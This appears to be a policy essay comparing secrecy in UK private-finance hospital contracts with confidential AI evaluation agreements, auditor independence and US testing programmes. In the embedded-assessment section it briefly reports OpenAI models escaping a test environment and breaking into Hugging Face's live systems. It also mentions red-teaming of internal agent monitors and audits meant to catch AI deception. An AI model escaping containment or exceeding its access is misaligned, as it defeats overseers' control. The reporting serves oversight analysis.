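An appeal of that kind could take years, as a case under Scotland's separate freedom of information law shows. In January 2005 May Docherty asked NHS Lothian for its PFI contract with Consort, the project company behind the new Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. The health board refused to release any of it. It said it owed Consort a duty of confidence and Consort would not consent to disclosure, although an English trust had, with its own partner's agreement, released details of a similar contract.

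The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Decision 190/2007* (2007) describes Docherty's appeal. The commissioner's office asked the board to explain why each part of the contract was confidential, and the board forwarded Consort's opinion. In October 2006 the office divided the contract into 127 sections and formally demanded reasons for each one. Consort then dropped its claim that the whole contract was confidential, but the board still offered only brief statements from Consort about the parts it wanted to protect.

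The board next argued that copying the contract would cost too much. It had originally sent the commissioner about 2,400 pages, but while working out the cost it discovered that the full contract had more than 8,000. The board's final estimate for an electronic copy was £603.55, just over the legal limit of £600, and the commissioner didn't accept it. On 22 October 2007, 33 months after the request, he ordered the board to release the contract without the personal data.

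Out-Law reported that NHS Lothian did not appeal and that Consort agreed not to sue. But the commissioner had ruled only that the board failed to make its case, so a better-prepared board might have kept some sections secret. Singleton (2008) argued in *Pointing which way?* that the decision was not the landmark campaigners took it for.

UNISON had already said in 2003 that Consort would receive £1.26 billion in total, as Stevenson (2010) recalled in *We said 11 years ago PFI was a bad deal*. Freedom of information added the investors' side of the deal. In *The Implications of Evidence Released Through Freedom of Information*, a submission to a Scottish parliamentary inquiry, Cuthbert and Cuthbert analysed the financial projections that Consort had prepared in the weeks before signing and called them prima facie evidence that investors expected large returns.

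The Sunday Herald's *Great PFI swindle* reported that shareholders in the Edinburgh hospital expected £168 million in dividends on £500,000 of equity, and that those in Hairmyres Hospital, near Glasgow, expected £89 million on £100. These ratios are misleading, because PFI investors usually put in most of their money as loans that rank behind the banks' and buy only a token amount of shares. Octagon, for instance, had £1 million of share capital and £32 million of such loans.

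The newspaper's broader and more informative figure is that investors across six projects expected to get back about twelve times what they had put in. If all the money arrived after 30 years, the return would be 8.6% a year, which is modest for a risky investment. If it arrived in equal yearly payments over that period, the return would be about 40% a year. Outsiders need the year-by-year projections in the financial model to tell which figure is closer to the actual return, so the model was more useful to them than the contract's total price.

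Health boards kept refusing to release hospital contracts and financial models after the Edinburgh release. In 2011 the Cuthberts asked NHS Forth Valley for the financial model of its PFI hospital and pointed out that Edinburgh's was already public. The board refused on grounds of confidentiality, according to *Decision 044/2013* (2013). *Decision 099/2018* (2018) reports that NHS Lothian withheld the contract and financial model for another hospital project in 2016, though this time it promised to publish redacted agreements the following month.

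### When officials had seen the terms

Defenders of confidentiality can reply that officials often knew about the bad terms and signed anyway. In Norwich, the health department and the Treasury both approved the business case for a contract that let Octagon keep any refinancing gain. The trust also chose not to explore bond finance seriously, because it estimated that each month of delay would add £700,000 to construction costs. In Vancouver, a confidential evaluation in March 2004 described the eventual winner's pricing as "very aggressive".

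Officials also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to ignorance, such as PFI's accounting advantages. In *Private Finance Initiative* (2011), the Treasury Committee wanted the government to remove those advantages. Pollock and colleagues quote a remark attributed to Jeremy Colman, a senior NAO official, that "the answer doesn't come out wrong very often" in the value-for-money test, because projects that failed it could not go ahead.

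This is a good reply to the claim that secrecy caused the bad bargains. Publishing last year's contracts won't change the mind of an official who already knows that a deal is poor and wants it for other reasons. Officials also don't always use the access they have. According to Local Government Lawyer, the PAC found in 2014 that only a third of government contracts let departments inspect the contractor's costs, and that departments rarely did so even when they could.

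But an official who knowingly signs a poor deal has a personal reason to keep it quiet, which makes confidentiality harder to defend. The Construction Index's *Call for transparency in public service contracts* (2014) reports the PAC's view that contractors supported more openness and that only the government wanted to keep commercial terms secret. Contractors may have found openness easy to endorse in front of MPs, and Consort certainly resisted it. Still, an agency that says it is protecting a firm's secrets may be protecting itself. Publication could make such officials more careful, even if it taught them nothing about the deal. Studies of contracts that governments have published could test whether it does.

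### What the critics should expect of AI evaluation

If critics of confidential public contracts are right, confidential agreements to evaluate AI models should go wrong in similar ways. Their position implies four predictions, each of which could turn out to be false.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies claim confidentiality by default | An agency refuses to release a whole agreement and relies on the firm's view of what is sensitive | Agencies publish agreements unprompted, with a reason for each redaction |
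| Nobody can compare evaluators | Neither officials nor outsiders can set two evaluators' prices, access and findings side by side | An agency has two evaluators test the same model and publishes the comparison |
| Terms that favour the firm come out late | An audit, leak or lawsuit reveals them a year or more after signing | The parties publish them at signing, or agreements released later contain none |
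| Nobody evaluates the programme | Five years after the first agreements, no government has published what the testing achieved and cost | A government publishes an evaluation with data that outsiders can check |

Confidentiality by default wouldn't be much evidence for either side, since people who defend secrecy expect it too. The two sides disagree about how much of the secrecy would hold up if someone reviewed an agreement clause by clause. In Edinburgh, the claim that everything was secret failed as soon as the commissioner asked about each section. If most of the redactions in an AI agreement proved justified under the same kind of review, that would support the defenders of secrecy.

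A lack of comparison could also have an innocent cause. One evaluator may test for help with chemical weapons and another for hacking, which makes their scores hard to compare. Agencies could still compare how much access each evaluator had, how long it spent and whether it could publish freely.

Any favourable terms in these contracts are probably not financial. Scale AI's agreement with the US government's testing centre has no contract price, so a hidden profit margin like those in PFI is unlikely there. A firm might instead have gained exclusive rights to sell a test that government scientists helped design, or a developer might have gained a veto over publication. Late discovery would also do more damage than it did in PFI. The NAO reported on the Norwich refinancing seven years after the trust signed the contract, which still had 32 years to run. A veto discovered after seven years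 would concern a model that its developer had long since replaced.

The prediction about programme evaluation is the easiest to check, because it doesn't depend on a leak. The NAO pointed out in 2009 that PFI had not been robustly evaluated, and it still hadn't been by 2018. Secrecy may have been one reason, but the tests of value were also flawed. If AI testing has no evaluation after five years, the critics would still have to show that officials withheld useful data, because officials may not know how to measure what the testing achieved.

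## The case for independent auditors instead of published contracts

Even after the Edinburgh hospital contract was published, few taxpayers could have read its thousands of pages and worked out whether the deal was good. They might have learned more from the opinion of a competent, independent reviewer who had read the papers. Shareholders rely on this kind of opinion when they read an auditor's report on a company's accounts without seeing its ledgers.

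People who want independent auditors for AI care less about publishing contracts than about who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator. For PFI, John Hutton could rely on the National Audit Office, which neither the health department nor its contractors could dismiss. AI testing has no equivalent, so advocates of independent auditing have to design one.

### How much an audit could establish

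*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design. It argues that publication alone can't justify trust in the leading developers, because many important details should stay confidential and others take expertise to interpret. It proposes that outside auditors get deep but secure access to private information, check the developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against the relevant standards.

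Some proponents of independent auditing want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. A developer might run a well-guarded public chatbot alongside an internal version with fewer restrictions and more access to the company's systems. An auditor who tested only the chatbot could assess it accurately and still miss the danger from the internal version. The developer might also loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the test, which would change what the system can do even if the underlying model stayed the same.

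Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What it can establish | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
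| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
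| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest difference is between the second and third levels. At the first two, an auditor can catch a careless company but probably not a dishonest one. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone was achieving. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. They describe AAL-4 as good enough for a treaty, such as one in which the United States and China had to verify each other's compliance.

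The strength of an auditor's finding therefore depends on the auditor's time and access. "We found no evidence that the model can help with a new kind of cyberattack" is weak reassurance after three weeks of sending prompts, and much stronger after a year with access to the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state the audit's level and exclusions, including any access that the developer refused.

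### New laws and embedded assessors

American legislators are starting to create a profession that could do this work. Its members, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws so far. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate IVOs but doesn't oblige any developer to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five IVOs.

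Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by an independent verification organization licensed through the Commerce Department.

SB 315 requires developers to be audited, but it seems to let them choose the auditor. In the passage that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes, a developer must "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the law. A company that retains an auditor normally chooses and pays it, and can replace it the following year. A yearly audit also suits some subjects better than others. Brundage and colleagues think yearly or half-yearly reviews are enough for a company's governance and safety culture, but warn that findings about an AI system can become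 misleading within weeks. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to one version and one use of a system, so that a pass wouldn't carry over to the next release.

Some evaluators now work inside the developers. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out the first in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

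METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such assessments continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or a similar body.

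The first programme to follow those early visits is more limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

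OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair, because an assessor with this much access can examine how a safeguard works but is unlikely to hear from an engineer who saw a manager ignore it.

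### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide some of the best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays competent professional auditors. From 1996, a court order required heavily polluting plants there to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers probably will under the Illinois law.

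As safeguards, the court had required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and allowed auditors who filed inaccurate reports to be stripped of their certificates. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher.

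They worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which ran for two years and worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
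- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

To set the bonus, the researchers took each pollutant p and divided the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged these gaps separately for water and air, and then combined the two:

Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2.

A score of zero meant that an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings exactly. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

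Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

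The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They expected the changes to depend on one another. A plant that still chose its auditor could keep rewarding leniency despite the re-checks, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could still take a bribe.

Part of this design would be easy to copy for AI. A second evaluator could repeat a random share of the first one's tests on the same version of the model. The share would probably have to be higher than in Gujarat, because an AI evaluator carries out fewer audits. Suppose each audit has a 20% chance of being re-checked. If an auditor falsifies ten audits, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one of them is re-checked. If an evaluator falsifies five, the chance is only 67%. Re-checking 36% of audits would raise the second figure to 89%.

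Other parts would be harder to copy. Pollution at an outlet has a true value that a second team can measure, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a company's safety culture is sound. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The experiment covered 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised groups evaluating frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred people in total. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, so a truthful report had consequences (whether AI developers act on unwelcome findings is a separate question).

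The experiment does give a reason to worry about some plans for IVOs. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, which promotes the idea, describes a competitive market of licensed verifiers that developers would opt into. Gujarat's auditors were also licensed and competed for work, but their customers were the plants, so they competed on price and could gain business from a reputation for leniency. Licensing would work better if someone other than the developer chose which licensed firm to use.

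### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI evaluators, but a dispute from 2024 and 2025 shows how a developer's money can affect what readers are told. In November 2024 the research non-profit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark, according to Fortune (2025). That same day Epoch released the fifth version of its paper, and the first to mention OpenAI's support.

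The terms became public in January, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had not known about the connection. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but didn't get permission until shortly before the launch of o3.

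Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, though only verbally. Epoch was partly at fault for the secrecy towards its contributors. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions did not know that an AI company was sponsoring the work, although the agreement had allowed Epoch to tell them.

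None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on new problems. At the time, Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

A reader who trusted Epoch's reputation in December 2024 would still not have known that the developer had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Both were terms of a confidential agreement. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page now lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

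### Money, marriages and future access

METR has tried to avoid this problem by refusing developers' money. It says donations fund its work, and according to its page on a donation site, it can't accept gifts made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. The rule appears to have tightened. In a post that seems to be older, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said the organization was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.

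Developers still give METR free access to their models and free computing credits, which may matter more to an evaluator than a fee. An evaluator can look for another client if it loses one, but only Anthropic can provide access to an unreleased Anthropic model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may soften their findings to protect future access, even when no payment depends on the result.

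Personal ties became a public issue in September 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano said he would serve on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

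His new role could also complicate later assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* names that committee as a place where evaluators could take serious concerns about OpenAI, and METR is one of the company's four embedded assessors. A complaint from METR might go to a committee that includes a METR investigator's spouse. He might well take it more seriously than another member would, but an outsider would reasonably want one of the two to step aside.

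METR has been open about such ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally disqualify anyone who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Unlike accountants, however, METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates. Its rules are stricter than theirs on money but looser on personal ties, and the Gujarat experiment is evidence mainly about money.

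Disclosure rules may not catch all of these ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funders and former employers that the forum's members share with the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that AEF-1 omits recent jobs at a developer, pending job offers and donors' stakes in AI companies, and that it is too lenient about family and friends.

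A pending job offer is probably the most serious of these gaps, because an evaluator may hope to work for a developer, which pays far more than a non-profit can. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction. But they warn that strict rules could leave too few qualified auditors, and suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work under someone else's lead. Brundage's own institute, AVERI, raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR's current rule would prohibit gifts from those employees.

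Closeness to developers hasn't stopped METR from publishing findings that a developer might dislike. Its November 2026 report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development alarmed people in the field, according to NPR. Some critics suspect the opposite bias. Curi notes that evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who joined the field because of those risks might overstate a danger. Publishing the evaluator's fee wouldn't reveal either bias.

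PFI had a similar problem with its advisers. Large accountancy firms worked for public bodies on some deals and for investors on others. In Vancouver, both firms that worked on the rail line's public sector comparator belonged to an association for public-private partnerships.

A firm in that position could have a conflict of interest without favouring any bidder. If it hoped to advise on future partnerships, it had a reason to want the current one to go ahead, whichever side was paying. A rule against working for both sides of one deal would not have removed that interest. AI evaluators have a comparable interest in staying on good terms with the few frontier developers. The NAO was more independent because it would audit public spending whether or not anyone signed another PFI contract.

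### Taking the choice away from the developer

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, proposes a plan similar to the Gujarat design. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, pay for audits from an industry fee and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would gain nothing by being lenient, because developers couldn't rehire them. Random re-checks would add the other main element of the Gujarat experiment.

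The opt-in fee is the weak point. A developer that expects a bad report could decline to join, and if a few large developers supply most of the money, the clearinghouse will have a reason to keep them happy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund under independent management, which could also lose contributors if contributions were voluntary. A law like SB 315 could solve the problem by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned. Developers would then have to take part and could no longer choose their own auditors.

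Brundage and colleagues mention other possible payers, including insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They don't endorse a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they want to see progress in moving away from direct payment by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

A second FAS proposal, Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), suggests using federally funded research and development centres to assess whether a model's hacking abilities meet the government's threshold for special treatment under an executive order of June 2026. These centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term technical work for agencies. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding. They already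 have secure facilities and specialist staff, though adding another assessor would take time. Another FAS proposal would create a new centre of this kind at the Commerce Department to develop ways to evaluate models. The new centre could compete with industry for staff.

The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and it already has contracts with the centres that Liu names. Federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model. An assessor could usefully tell the National Security Agency that the agency had misapplied its own threshold, but if the agency disagreed, the public might never hear about it. The clearinghouse paper warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. The centres would therefore be a better check on developers than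 on officials who want a model approved.

### When the auditor's own terms are secret

Supporters of publication can reply that if an auditor works under a secret contract, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and may have no more reason to do so. The FrontierMath dispute supports this argument, because Epoch was a respected evaluator whose contract prevented it from telling readers why they might doubt the result.

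Brundage and colleagues largely accept the point. They think some details of an audit's scope should stay private, but that readers need to know who carried out the audit, when, why and how to interpret it. They also want standard terms, partly so that developers can't shop around for the least demanding auditor. An auditor could safely disclose its income from the developer and the terms on publication, as well as who chose it, who can end the work and which requests for access the developer refused.

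The fee is worth publishing too. In Gujarat, plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Anyone who could compare the two figures had good reason to suspect that auditors were skipping measurements. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost $1 million or more, so an AI company that paid $50,000 for an audit it called AAL-2 would invite the same suspicion.

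Publishing a contract's terms would still not show whether the evaluator's findings are correct. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all knew how the system worked and agreed that it produced unreliable reports, but it continued. Duflo and colleagues could measure how unreliable the reports were only after sending a second team to repeat the readings. Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for company accounts after the Enron scandal. This body could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

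Outsiders have to trust somebody, but they could take much less on trust. If the auditor's terms were public and a second evaluator repeated a random share of the tests, a false conclusion would usually go undetected only if both made the same mistake or colluded. Either is less likely with 42 audit firms than in a field of a few hundred people, some of whom share an office.

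## How much outsiders can see of AI evaluation agreements

Outsiders can usually learn that a government has agreed to test a developer's models, but they can rarely read the agreement or the results. The clearest evidence comes from the United States, where the government's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with five leading developers. A non-profit has also sued to obtain the rules of a newer, more secretive system that the White House set up in 2026.

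### What CAISSI has published

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the total to five. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. NIST said in May 2026 that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's directives, but did not say what had changed.

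Six days after that short announcement, the Commerce Department had removed the details from its site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link led to an error message and later to the centre's own website.

Of the more than 40 evaluations that the centre had completed by then, about five had led to a published report:

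- Two reports in late 2024, written with Britain's institute, covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.
- A 2025 report by NIST covered several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.
- A report by CAISI (2025), released that December, measured among other things how far models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points.
- A report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the centre tested in April 2026, put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

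That is roughly one in eight. The fraction is approximate because one report can cover several models and NIST hasn't said what it counts as an evaluation.

The centre has mostly published evaluations for which it needed no agreement. Only the two reports from 2024 were about models from developers that had signed agreements. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the centre could test them without asking. The later reports that NIST lists are also about Chinese models: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI.

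The Kimi K3 report, by CAISI (2026) and Britain's AISI, shows how much testers can choose to publish. They had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a second test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its own choosing. The report gives the computing limits and notes that the simulated network had no active defenders.

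It also contains results for American models, for comparison. The most capable of them reached step 28.5 on average and ran their own code in about 20 of the 41 cases. The testers had switched off these models' safeguards, and developers' contracts with outside testers usually keep results of that kind confidential. The text gives averages and doesn't name the models. A similar summary could tell the public a good deal about an American model without helping an attacker much.

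The public usually learns what happens after a test from the developers. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Officials could have published a list of such fixes without the technical details. NIST says only that its agreements are "driving voluntary product improvements".

### Did the centre stop publishing?

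In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Republican Senator Ted Budd soon asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

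In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The halt can't have been complete, because the Kimi K3 report came out on 23 July and NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The centre is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

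Some subjects seem to have disappeared from the centre's reports. Representative Ro Khanna complained in August that it no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026). The CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2 is consistent with his complaint, since its stated aims were to assess capabilities, security and safeguards. The June instruction probably changed little for American models, because the centre had published no full report on one since 2024.

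The Associated Press also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre had no permanent director and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

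An informal reporting line is a problem for outsiders whichever group is right. If a finding changes after the testers report it and before the public sees it, no published document shows who had the authority to change it.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House system began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It deals mainly with models that could help people break into computer networks. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a model would go through these steps:

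1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's hacking abilities with a threshold. The tests are classified.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company receives it.
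4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model before its general release.

A trusted partner, such as a bank or power company, might use early access to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals get the same model. It might learn something about the model's abilities along the way, but the order doesn't require it to assess the model or report what it finds. So a longer list of trusted partners wouldn't mean more independent testing.

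The order leaves the most important definitions to officials. It doesn't define "covered frontier model," as the Congressional Research Service notes. According to Liu's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, the order also sets no criteria for trusted partners, and the NSA's director has a leading role in setting the threshold and deciding which models meet it.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. But developers had reason to doubt how free they were to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit critical of the administration, Anthropic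 could at first restore Mythos 5 only to an undisclosed group of trusted partners, and the department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. Although the department relied on export controls rather than the new order, a company deciding whether to volunteer would have noticed what happened to Anthropic.

Officials finished the detailed framework around the start of August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as covering certain models whose code the developers don't release. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details, and that officials went through them with industry in meetings on 4 August.

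Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). That day, a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a clear public framework (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) had reported in July that some technology companies shared policy groups' worries about the government's openness. PFI investors usually knew the terms that the public couldn't see, but an AI company outside the White House process may know only what newspapers have reported.

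The usual reasons for keeping test questions secret also apply to the NSA's tests and threshold, but not to a description of who may join, how long a review takes or how to appeal against a decision.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), sent on 7 August, asked several US agencies for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the system. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with AI. It didn't ask for CAISSI's agreements with developers, so the request can't show whether those could be kept confidential if challenged.

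Three weeks later, no agency had produced any records. The Office of the National Cyber Director had replied that it would need more than the standard 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the agencies to release the records or justify withholding them by the end of the month.

The White House science office then produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) published images of the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, and they were almost entirely greyed out. Readers could learn little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

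In a report the two sides filed with the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for both programmes and the terms that companies had received for GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the government's reply of 30 October as a refusal despite an agreement reached in September.

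The fullest published account of the reply is the blog Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which is based on the government's letter and its index of withheld records. Officials found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and released none.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
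| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index alone shows that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they must have chosen the first partners under other rules or none. The only record the government cited on legal authority was a draft executive order. The index listed nothing described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE.

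### The four exemptions

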